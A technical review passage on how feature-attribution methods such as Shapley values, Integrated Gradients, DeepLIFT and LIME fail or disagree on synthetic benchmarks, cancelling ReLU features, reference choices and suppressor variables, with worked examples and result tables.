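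Some methods try to account for interactions by also scoring each pair of features. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that on three-way exclusive-or, some of these methods return zero for every pair and others return 1/4 or −1/4. The zeros miss the interaction, and the nonzero scores assign it to pairs that have no effect without the third input.

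Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much each feature reduces the model's error in different contexts. For three-way exclusive-or, an input reduces the expected squared error by 0 on its own and by 1/2 when the other two are known. Those two numbers describe the rule better than any single score but, unlike an attribution, they don't divide one prediction among the inputs.

### Random logical formulae

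In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) tested attribution methods on many combinations of these rules. They generated ten random formulae for each size from 3 to 10 variables. Monotonic formulae used only AND and OR, so making a variable true could never turn the output false. Non-monotonic formulae could also use NOT and exclusive-or. For each formula, they trained a network with 12 inputs until its output was always correct. The formula ignored at least two of these inputs. They then used the attribution methods to explain the network's output for every possible assignment of true and false to the inputs.

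Their ground truth is the degree of responsibility, which comes from the theory of causation. To find it for one variable, count the fewest other variables that someone would have to change before changing this one reverses the output. Changing those others alone must leave the output as it was. If the count is $k$, the responsibility is

$$r = \frac{1}{k + 1}$$

In "true AND true", changing either variable reverses the output, so both have a responsibility of 1. In "true OR true", changing one variable reverses the output only if the other is changed first, so both have a responsibility of 1/2. A variable that the formula ignores has a responsibility of 0. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues prefer this measure to the one in an earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues, which counted a variable as relevant only if changing it alone would reverse the output, so that neither variable in "true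 OR true" was relevant.

They compare attributions with responsibilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that can handle zeros. A value of 0 means the two match exactly.

| Method | Monotonic, 3 variables | Monotonic, 10 variables | Non-monotonic, 3 variables | Non-monotonic, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
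| Integrated Gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Gradient | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| Input times gradient | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX is the researchers' own method, and this ground truth favours it because it searches for responsibility directly. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did best among the other methods. The divergence of the Shapley values almost doubled as the formulae grew.

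Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the Shapley results to exclusive-or, where a true value can raise or lower the output depending on the other variables. An estimate therefore depends heavily on which combinations it happens to include. This may be part of the reason, but exact Shapley values would also differ from responsibility, even without exclusive-or.

In the formula "$x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$)" with all three variables true, $x_1$ becomes decisive only after $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ each become decisive only after $x_1$ changes. Each variable therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, or 1/3 when scaled so that the three sum to 1. With an all-false reference, the exact Shapley values are 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/6 for each of the others, because $x_1$ can make the formula true on its own. The divergence between these two answers is 0.057 (with natural logarithms),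 even though neither contains any estimation error.

There is no more reason to expect Integrated Gradients to match responsibility, since it also gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 when applied to the same rule written as the formula $x_1 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$. Its lower divergences must therefore depend partly on how the trained networks behave at values between true and false, which the logical rule does not cover. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suspect that gradients spread credit over several inputs, which would lower the divergence but overrate inputs that are not decisive.

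They also repeated the earlier benchmark's test, which checks whether the relevant variables get the highest scores. For a plain AND, Shapley values passed on 88% of assignments, DeepLIFT on 96% and KernelSHAP on 7%. For exclusive-or, these figures fell to 69%, 83% and 2%. KernelSHAP's failure on a plain AND matches the XAI-Units results. Both tests used Captum's version of KernelSHAP, so the failures may reflect that software and its settings more than Shapley values.

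### The explainer's errors and the model's errors

When a method's explanation of a trained model disagrees with the formula that generated the data, the error may come from the method or the model. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, runs each synthetic test twice to separate these sources. The first run applies the method to the true formula, so any error comes from the method. The second applies it to models fitted to 3,000 noisy rows generated from the formula, so errors can also come from the model.

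Oh tested methods that score pairs of features. One of them, k-SII, which extends Shapley values to interactions, had to rank the pairs that really interact above all others. Its precision was 1.000 on the true formulas, which included products, exclusive-or and a three-way interaction. On random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, it fell to about 0.94 or 0.95.

One of Oh's formulas was additive, so it had no interactions. k-SII gave every pair a score of exactly zero on the formula itself. The largest pair score was 0.042 standard deviations of the output on a random forest fitted to the formula's data, and 0.012 on a neural network. A forest's output changes in steps, which can create small interactions that the formula lacks. A method that detects them may be describing the forest correctly, even though its scores would count as errors when compared with the formula.

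The same reasoning applies to the networks that Lee and colleagues trained. On AND, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from random orders had errors of 0.044 and 0.045, far above their results on hand-built networks. Some of the trained networks may not have learned AND, even though their predictions had a mean squared error of only 0.001. Ten random inputs are all true only about once in 1,024 rows, so a network that always answered "false" would have a mean squared error of about 0.004 without computing AND. If some of the trained networks learned something close to this, the low attribution scores were correct.

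### Equal scores for features that act differently

Even an exact score for the correct model can fail to show how a feature affects the output. Oh compares two rules on features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, where a feature counts as "high" above 0.5. The first rule is an OR, applied to an input where both features are high, and the second is an AND, applied to an input where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low.

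| | OR, both high | AND, only $x_1$ high |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 |
| Expected output, nothing known | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Expected output, only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Expected output, only $x_2$ known | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Interaction score of the pair | −1/4 | −1/4 |

In the OR, $x_1$ is redundant because $x_2$ is enough by itself. In the AND, the low value of $x_2$ prevents $x_1$ from having any effect. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the same in both cases, and so is the interaction score. The Shapley value of $x_2$ differs, at 1/8 in the OR and −3/8 in the AND, but a reader has to know which feature $x_1$ interacts with to use this difference.

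Oh's solution compares a feature's effect alone with its effect alongside the other features. If the effect shrinks alongside them, the method checks whether the other features produce a similar effect without it. If they do, it labels the feature redundant. Otherwise, it labels the feature switched off. On fitted models, this rule identified 74% of redundant features and 76% of switched-off ones. A rule that used only the Shapley value of $x_1$ and the pair's interaction score identified none. Applying Oh's rule to Shapley-based scores worked about as well as Oh's own calculation, so Shapley methods can provide the necessary information, but not in a single score per feature.

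On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of these pairs got different labels. For two wines, the alcohol content had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175. In the first wine it acted almost independently of the other features, but in the second the other features amplified its effect.

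## Zero gradients, jumps and the choice of reference input

Input times gradient failed on logical rules because the slope at the input gave no information about the effect of a larger change. Sundararajan and colleagues isolate this problem in a network with one feature and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for all larger $x$. Researchers call this saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is also 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 1.

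Integrated Gradients with a reference input of 0 gives the expected score of 1. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. The method multiplies this average by the distance, 2, to get the score.

Saturation can still affect Integrated Gradients, because part of the straight path it integrates along may cross a flat region. If the region were perfectly flat, the slope there would be zero and add nothing to the attribution. In a real network the output is only nearly flat, and Zhuo and Ge (2024) argue in *IG²* that the small, irregular slopes in such regions accumulate as noise. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) raises the same problem.

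### Two features that cancel

Integrated Gradients fails completely if the gradient is zero along the whole line from the reference to the input. An example is $f(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a - 10b)$ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. At each point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line with $\alpha > 0$, the ReLU receives $-9\alpha$, which is negative, so the output and both derivatives are zero. Both features therefore get a score of 0.

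Yet $b$ matters, since setting it to zero would raise the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value includes this effect. Switching on $a$ first raises the output by 1, and then switching on $b$ lowers it by 1. In the opposite order, neither step changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 for $a$ and −1/2 for $b$.

| Method, reference (0, 0) | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
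| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | −1 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the output is 0 at both ends of the line and the scores of 0 and 0 add up to the correct total. The sharp corner of the ReLU doesn't cause the problem either, since *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that smooth approximations of a ReLU network lead to the same scores.

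Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give a medical version. A unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack computes $\text{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for chest pain and $x_2$ for pain that gets worse with breathing, a sign that a heart attack is less likely. For a patient with both, gradient-based methods give both symptoms a score of zero, so a doctor would see no sign that the second symptom had cancelled out the first.

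Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Two features that conflict at one neuron may also affect the output through other neurons, so this doesn't mean that half of all attributions are wrong.

Their own method, CAFE, tracks each feature's positive and negative effects separately through the network. The user sets how much of a cancelled effect to count. For $\text{ReLU}(a - 10b)$, the middle setting gives 1/2 and −1/2, and the highest gives 1 and −1. The highest setting was the most accurate in all their synthetic experiments. It counts cancelled effects in full, so its accuracy depends partly on whether the expected scores also count them in full.

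The advantage was less consistent on real data. Dejl and colleagues measured infidelity, the error in predicting how the output changes when the inputs change. On credit applications, CAFE's middle setting had an infidelity of 11.89, against 13.81 for Integrated Gradients and 12.39 for Shapley values from random orders. On the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the three were almost equal, at 11.94, 12.01 and 11.92.

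### Conflicting features in XAI-Units

In the XAI-Units task with cancelling features, Lee and colleagues give each of ten numbers its own switch. As in the earlier example, a number that would add 4 should score 4, and the switch that cancels it should score −4. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Hand-built networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.055 | 0.068 |
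| LIME with lasso | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

The three gradient-based methods have the same error on the hand-built networks, 0.175, because they all give zero to both features in a cancelled pair. In the example, each of their scores is off by 4. The exact Shapley values, 2 and −2, are each off by 2, so their squared error is a quarter as large. A quarter of 0.175 is 0.044, so most of the Shapley error of 0.055 comes from the test's rule for dividing credit, and the rest is probably sampling noise. KernelSHAP's much larger error again suggests poor estimation.

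Integrated Gradients' error fell to 0.060 on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are zero. In the hand-built networks, the switch shuts off the hidden units completely.

The errors on the trained networks also suggest how they behave between the two settings of the switch. Suppose a network learns something like $x(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the switch. At $x = 4$ and $c = 1$, Integrated Gradients then gives 2 and −2, the same as the Shapley value, while input times gradient gives 0 and −4. Relative to 0.175, these scores would have errors of 0.044 and 0.088. The measured errors, 0.060 and 0.108, are both slightly higher, as expected if the networks learned the formula imperfectly.

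Integrated Gradients therefore fails on some implementations of cancellation but not on others that make the same predictions for every row of data, so a user can't tell from a network's accuracy which kind it is.

### Kinks and steep slopes

At a kink, the output changes continuously but the gradient jumps. For $\text{ReLU}(x - 100)$, moving $x$ from 99.99 to 100.01 raises the output by only 0.01, but it changes the gradient from 0 to 1 and input times gradient from 0 to 100.01. The Integrated Gradients score with a reference of 0 rises by only 0.01, because it must equal the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at the reference.

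XAI-Units has a task with such kinks, which Lee and colleagues call shattered gradients. This task has no correct attributions, so the table shows how much the attributions can change when the input changes slightly. Lower numbers mean steadier attributions. The table also shows the mean squared errors for a second task, in which a feature matters because its value is zero.

| Method | Kinks, hand-built | Kinks, trained | Meaningful zero, hand-built | Meaningful zero, trained |
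|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.825 | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.896 | 17.943 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.896 | 17.510 | 0.000 | 0.351 |
| Input times gradient | 1.896 | 96.579 | 11.899 | 0.953 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.089 | 4.652 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| LIME without a penalty | 1.972 | 55.196 | 0.000 | 0.247 |
| LIME with lasso | 2.796 | 2.825 | 0.004 | 0.230 |

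On the trained networks, input times gradient was more than five times as unstable as Integrated Gradients, which fits the example above. On the hand-built networks, the two were equally unstable. This would happen if the gradient stayed the same along the line from zero to the input, as it does in a ReLU network with no bias terms.

Steady scores aren't necessarily correct, since a method that always returned zero would be steady. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, add that some systems react strongly to small changes, for example near a tipping point. An accurate explanation of a model of such a system may have to change abruptly too.

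Very steep slopes can make the numerical estimate of Integrated Gradients wrong. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 between $x = 1.005$ and $x = 1.006$ and is flat elsewhere. With an input of 2, a reference of 0 and 100 steps, the points are 0.02 apart, so they all miss the climb and the estimate is 0. If one point fell on the climb, the estimate would be 20, because the slope there is 1,000. The exact score is 1. In this example, comparing the total with the change in output would reveal the error. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it uses only the outputs at 0 and 2.

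If the output is flat except for jumps, even the exact integral is 0, because the derivative is zero wherever it exists. Completeness then fails, because its proof requires a continuous function.

### When zero carries information

Lee and colleagues use heart rate to motivate the meaningful-zero task. A heart rate of 0 is vital information, so they say a method should ideally give it a nonzero score. In their networks, a feature with the value 0 multiplies part of the output.

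Six of the seven methods have almost no error on the hand-built networks, but this doesn't show that they detect meaningful zeros. The correct scores come from setting each feature to zero. This changes nothing if the feature is already zero, so its "correct" score is 0. The methods also use zero as the reference, so they give the same answer. The test therefore counts a score of 0 as correct for these features, although its designers wanted to expose that score as a mistake.

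Input times gradient also assigns an attribution of 0 to every feature whose value is 0, so its large error must come from features with nonzero values.

Changing the reference, not the method, would solve the heart-rate problem. If the reference is a normal heart rate, a rate of 0 is far from it, so both Integrated Gradients and SHAP can give it a large score. Similarly, in image models, black pixels get a score of zero when the reference is black.

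### The same prediction from different references

The product $f(a, b) = ab$ shows how much the reference matters. At (1, 1) the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, $a$ doesn't change between the reference and the input, so it gets 0 and $b$ gets 1.

| Reference | Output at the reference | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
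|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1 every time, and the Shapley value gives the same scores. Choosing a reference whose output is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, therefore doesn't determine how the credit is divided among the features.

The choice of reference input $x'$ changes the scores even for a weighted sum, where each score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) tested this effect on the scores for a climate network.

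A climate model produced 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100. The network received a map of one year's temperatures at 10,512 grid points from one simulation, and had to predict that year's global temperature averaged over all 80. To do this, it had to pick out the warming that the simulations share and ignore natural variation such as El Niño. Its average error was about 0.07°C.

For one map of the year 2022 the network predicted 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with four references:

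| Reference | Prediction at the reference | Sum of the scores | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, northern and southern oceans |

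The Himalayas were among the most important regions when the reference was 1850–1880 but not when it was all zeros. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño pattern, but this pattern received little attribution, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

The experiment shows that the choice of reference can matter more than the choice of method. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps when they used the same reference. Mamalakis and colleagues think this is because the network was small and nearly linear, so the agreement may not extend to networks with strong interactions. They warn that two methods can seem to disagree when only their references differ. The experiment doesn't show which reference is best, because nobody knows the correct scores for this network.

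### A test with known equations

Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a standard example of chaos. Because the true equations were known, they could replace the network's derivatives with those of the equations in the formulas for the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. This gave three sets of physical scores.

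Each kind of method matched the physical scores built from its own formula. With one variant excluded, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching set, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a set built from a different formula. Exact Shapley values grouped with Integrated Gradients because both used the average state as the reference.

Part of this result was certain in advance, because applying the same formula to an accurate copy of a function should give similar scores. The test therefore can't show that any of the formulas is right. It is more informative about the network, whose attributions differed most from the physical ones in the calm regions, where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors don't grow much there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes. Anyone who used the equations as the ground truth would wrongly blame the attribution method for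 these differences.

### Changing the path

Researchers have also tried to improve Integrated Gradients by replacing the straight-line path, which can help for $\text{ReLU}(a - 10b)$. A path that raises $a$ first and then $b$ gives them scores of 1 and −1, while a path that raises $b$ first gives both a score of 0. Averaging each input's scores over the two paths gives its Shapley value. Moving the reference can also reveal the conflict between $a$ and $b$. With (1, 0) as the reference, the straight line gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of −1.

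Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², changes both the path and the reference. It alters the input in small steps, each time following the gradient that brings the network's internal representation closer to that of an example from another class. The altered inputs form the path, and the last one is the reference. The path is meant to leave flat regions quickly. Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than earlier methods on images, text questions and maps of faults in silicon wafers.

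But IG² needs a nonzero gradient to begin its search. If a network consisted only of the unit $\text{ReLU}(a - 10b)$, the gradient at (1, 1) would be zero and the search would have no direction to follow. A larger network usually has other active units, but the conflict between $a$ and $b$ in this unit would still not guide the search.

Other recent methods use image generators to produce curved paths through realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods change the reference along with the path, so an improvement could come from either. They show that if the endpoints stay the same, a new path can't change the total attribution, only how it is divided among features. If the model has no interactions between features, the path makes no difference.

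They tested the two changes separately on three sets of photographs and two image networks. First they straightened each curved path while keeping its ends fixed. For paths generated by a diffusion model, the straight line did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and the curve in 3. For paths generated by a flow model, the straight line did better in 10 and the curve in 13, with no clear difference in 25.

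Next they dropped the generator and used random noise as the reference. Averaging over straight paths from 16 noise images beat averaging over 16 varied paths from one noise image in 40 of 48 comparisons and lost only one. The straight-path method also ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.09, compared with 0.26 for Integrated Gradients with a black reference.

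These experiments provide good evidence against computationally heavy curved paths, but weaker evidence that noise is the best reference. They used real photographs, for which nobody knows the correct scores. Kavak and Wachinger also replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably closer to mid-grey, the average of the noise images, than to black. Picard and colleagues found that the choice of replacement can change which method scores best on a deletion test.

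### What a complete score can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that holds for every choice of path. It considers users who want to know how a model behaves near an input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

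- The reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and follow a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. The saturation example shows why. With one feature, completeness forces the score at $x = 2$ to equal $f(2) - f(0)$, whatever the model does near 2. All three of these models get a score of 1:

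| Model | Output just above $x = 2$ | Integrated Gradients and Shapley value | Gradient at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | Stays the same | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | Rises | 1 | 1/2 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | Falls | 1 | −1 |

A user who sees only the score can't tell whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The gradient distinguishes the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to small enough changes, although it can fail for larger ones.

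They state the result in terms of a test. Its sensitivity is the share of cases in which it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the share in which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. In the worst case over all possible models, any test based only on a complete and linear score satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves 1. The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP do satisfy completeness and linearity.

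The models in the table are hard to tell apart because the score depends on how they behave far from the input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls this result unsurprising because a linear explanation can't capture a highly nonlinear model. But these models have at most two straight pieces, so complexity doesn't explain why they are hard to tell apart.

A more serious objection is that the worst case may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a proof and with experiments. They prove that, for simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time under certain references. They also trained networks on eight real datasets and tested whether each method's scores could be used to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether the output was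 sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The experiments on direction are weaker evidence against the methods than they look, because they treat a higher score as evidence that raising the feature helps. This can fail even for a linear model. If a higher income always helps but the applicant's income is below the reference, the score for income, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, is negative. Dividing the score by $x_i - x'_i$ would recover the correct direction. The sign of $x_i - x'_i$ may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum than when it was the average, since the difference from the minimum is never negative.

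To find out how small changes to an input affect a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to ten chosen pixels, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

A score relative to a reference can still be correct. People often explain an outcome by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, and Sundararajan and colleagues justify the reference in this way. In the saturation example, the output is 1 instead of 0 because $x$ is 2 instead of 0, so the score of 1 is correct for someone asking about that difference. The gradient of 0 is also correct for someone asking what a small increase in $x$ would do, since it would do nothing. Similarly, "which regions made 2022 warmer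 than 1850–1880?" is a reasonable question about the climate network, even though the answer doesn't predict what one more degree in the Himalayas would do.

The theorem does rule out the common reading that a score near zero means a feature has no effect. A feature's effects in different combinations can cancel, as they do in exclusive-or. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

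## Correlated inputs and suppressor variables

A feature that affects the output can get a score of zero. The reverse problem also occurs: a feature that carries no information about the label can get one of the largest scores. Two features are enough to produce it. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and another records the noise alone:

$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise $\eta$ is independent of it. Alone, $x_1$ predicts the label imperfectly and $x_2$ does not predict it at all. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly by subtracting the noise.

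Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, the prevalence of a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Age is a suppressor here because normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects each reading for the patient's age.

### Scores for pure noise

If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiplies each weight by the feature's value and gives (4, −3). Marginal SHAP, which fills in absent features from random rows, gives the same scores if the noise averages zero.

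The scores correctly add up to 1, but a reader would mistake the −3 for strong evidence against the label 1. A noise value of 3 is equally likely with either label, so it isn't evidence for or against either one.

| Method at (4, 3) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Ablation, reference (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| Marginal SHAP | 4 | −3 |
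| Conditional SHAP | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

The conditional scores assume Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. Knowing only that $x_1$ is 4 makes the label 1 more likely and raises the expected output from 0 to 0.42. Adding $x_2$ then raises it to 1, an increase of 0.58. If $x_2$ is added first, the expected output doesn't change, so the score of $x_2$ is the average of 0.58 and 0, or 0.29. If the label were −1 and the noise still 3, $x_1$ would be 2 and the score of $x_2$ would be −0.61. The same value of $x_2$ can therefore count for or against the label 1, depending on $x_1$.

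### The general two-feature result

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores for a more general case, in which each feature has its own noise and the two noises are only partly correlated. The noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the label. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

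The factor $\alpha$ only sets the overall scale. The quantity $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ is the best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ given $x_2$, and the classifier subtracts it from $x_1$.

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value. This weight is useful because the subtraction cuts the noise variance in $x_1$ from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises the best achievable accuracy from about 87% to 97%. Wilming and colleagues point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the other one, so keeping only the top-scored features doesn't solve the problem.

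For these values, the methods give the following scores, where $h(x_1)$ is the noise one would expect in $x_1$ after seeing only $x_1$:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME without bins | proportional to 0.70 | proportional to −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | $0.70x_1$ | $-0.71x_2$ |
| Marginal SHAP | $0.70x_1$ | $-0.71x_2$ |
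| Conditional SHAP | $0.70x_1 - 0.36x_2 - 0.22h(x_1)$ | $0.22h(x_1) - 0.36x_2$ |
| Pattern method | 0.91 | 0 |

The LIME row relies on Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the slopes of a linear function.

Wilming and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients contains the squares of the features, which doesn't follow from the method's definition. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$. Their conclusion still holds, because the suppressor gets a nonzero score whenever the noises are correlated and its value differs from the reference.

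The pattern method, from 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For $x_2$ this covariance is zero, because the noise it shares with $x_1$ contributes $\alpha c s_1 s_2$ and its own weight contributes $-\alpha (c s_1/s_2)\,s_2^2$, which cancel. For $x_1$ the covariance is $\alpha\,[1 + s_1^2(1 - c^2)]$, or 0.91. The method separates suppressors from informative features by using the training data as well as the model. But it returns one set of scores for the whole dataset and doesn't explain individual predictions.

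A deletion test would not reveal the problem. Wilming and colleagues calculate how much setting a feature's weight to zero increases the squared error. With the values above, removing $x_1$ adds 1.02 to the error and removing $x_2$ adds 0.25, so a method that gives $x_2$ a substantial score would score well on this test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests share the limitations of the methods they evaluate.

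The analysis is limited because real suppressors are rarely fully independent of the label. If $x_2$ contained even a little of the signal, it should receive a nonzero score, but Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large.

### A linear test with 64 pixels

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label controls two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies independently of the label, controls two more, in the upper left and upper right. The two patterns overlap in the upper left, so a classifier can read the distractor from the upper right and subtract it from the upper left. Every pixel also has correlated noise. The correct region contains only the pixels that the label affects, so any attribution in the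 right half of the image is a false positive.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfect at the highest strength. They scored the attributions by their AUC, where 0.5 is chance. LIME's median AUC levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features did moderately well. The pattern method and its extensions to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1.

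Some methods gave more attribution to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal. Wilming and colleagues suggest that these methods show how the classifier extracts the signal rather than where the signal is. Attribution to the distractor is a reasonable description of how the classifier works, but it counts as an error in this test.

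The study did not include Integrated Gradients. But for a linear classifier with a zero baseline, the method gives each pixel a score equal to its weight times its value, so it would also highlight the upper right corner.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored best, but their maps for a single image closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. This doesn't lower their scores, because the correct region is the same for every image. A user would learn little from such a map about why a particular image got its label.

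### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to tasks that a linear model can't solve. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The network has to use a T-shaped and an L-shaped piece in one of four ways:

- Linear: a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the piece multiplies the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
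- Moving pieces: each image has a T or an L at a random position and rotation.
- Exclusive-or: each image has both pieces, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, the same noise heavily blurred, and photographs. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels beside a piece become suppressors, which a network can use to estimate and subtract the brightness behind the piece.

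Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images per dataset and trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network, plus a linear model for the linear task only. They then ran 16 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The correct region is the piece or, where the positions are fixed, both places where a piece could appear, since an empty place is also informative. They measured the earth mover's distance and the share of attribution inside the correct region.

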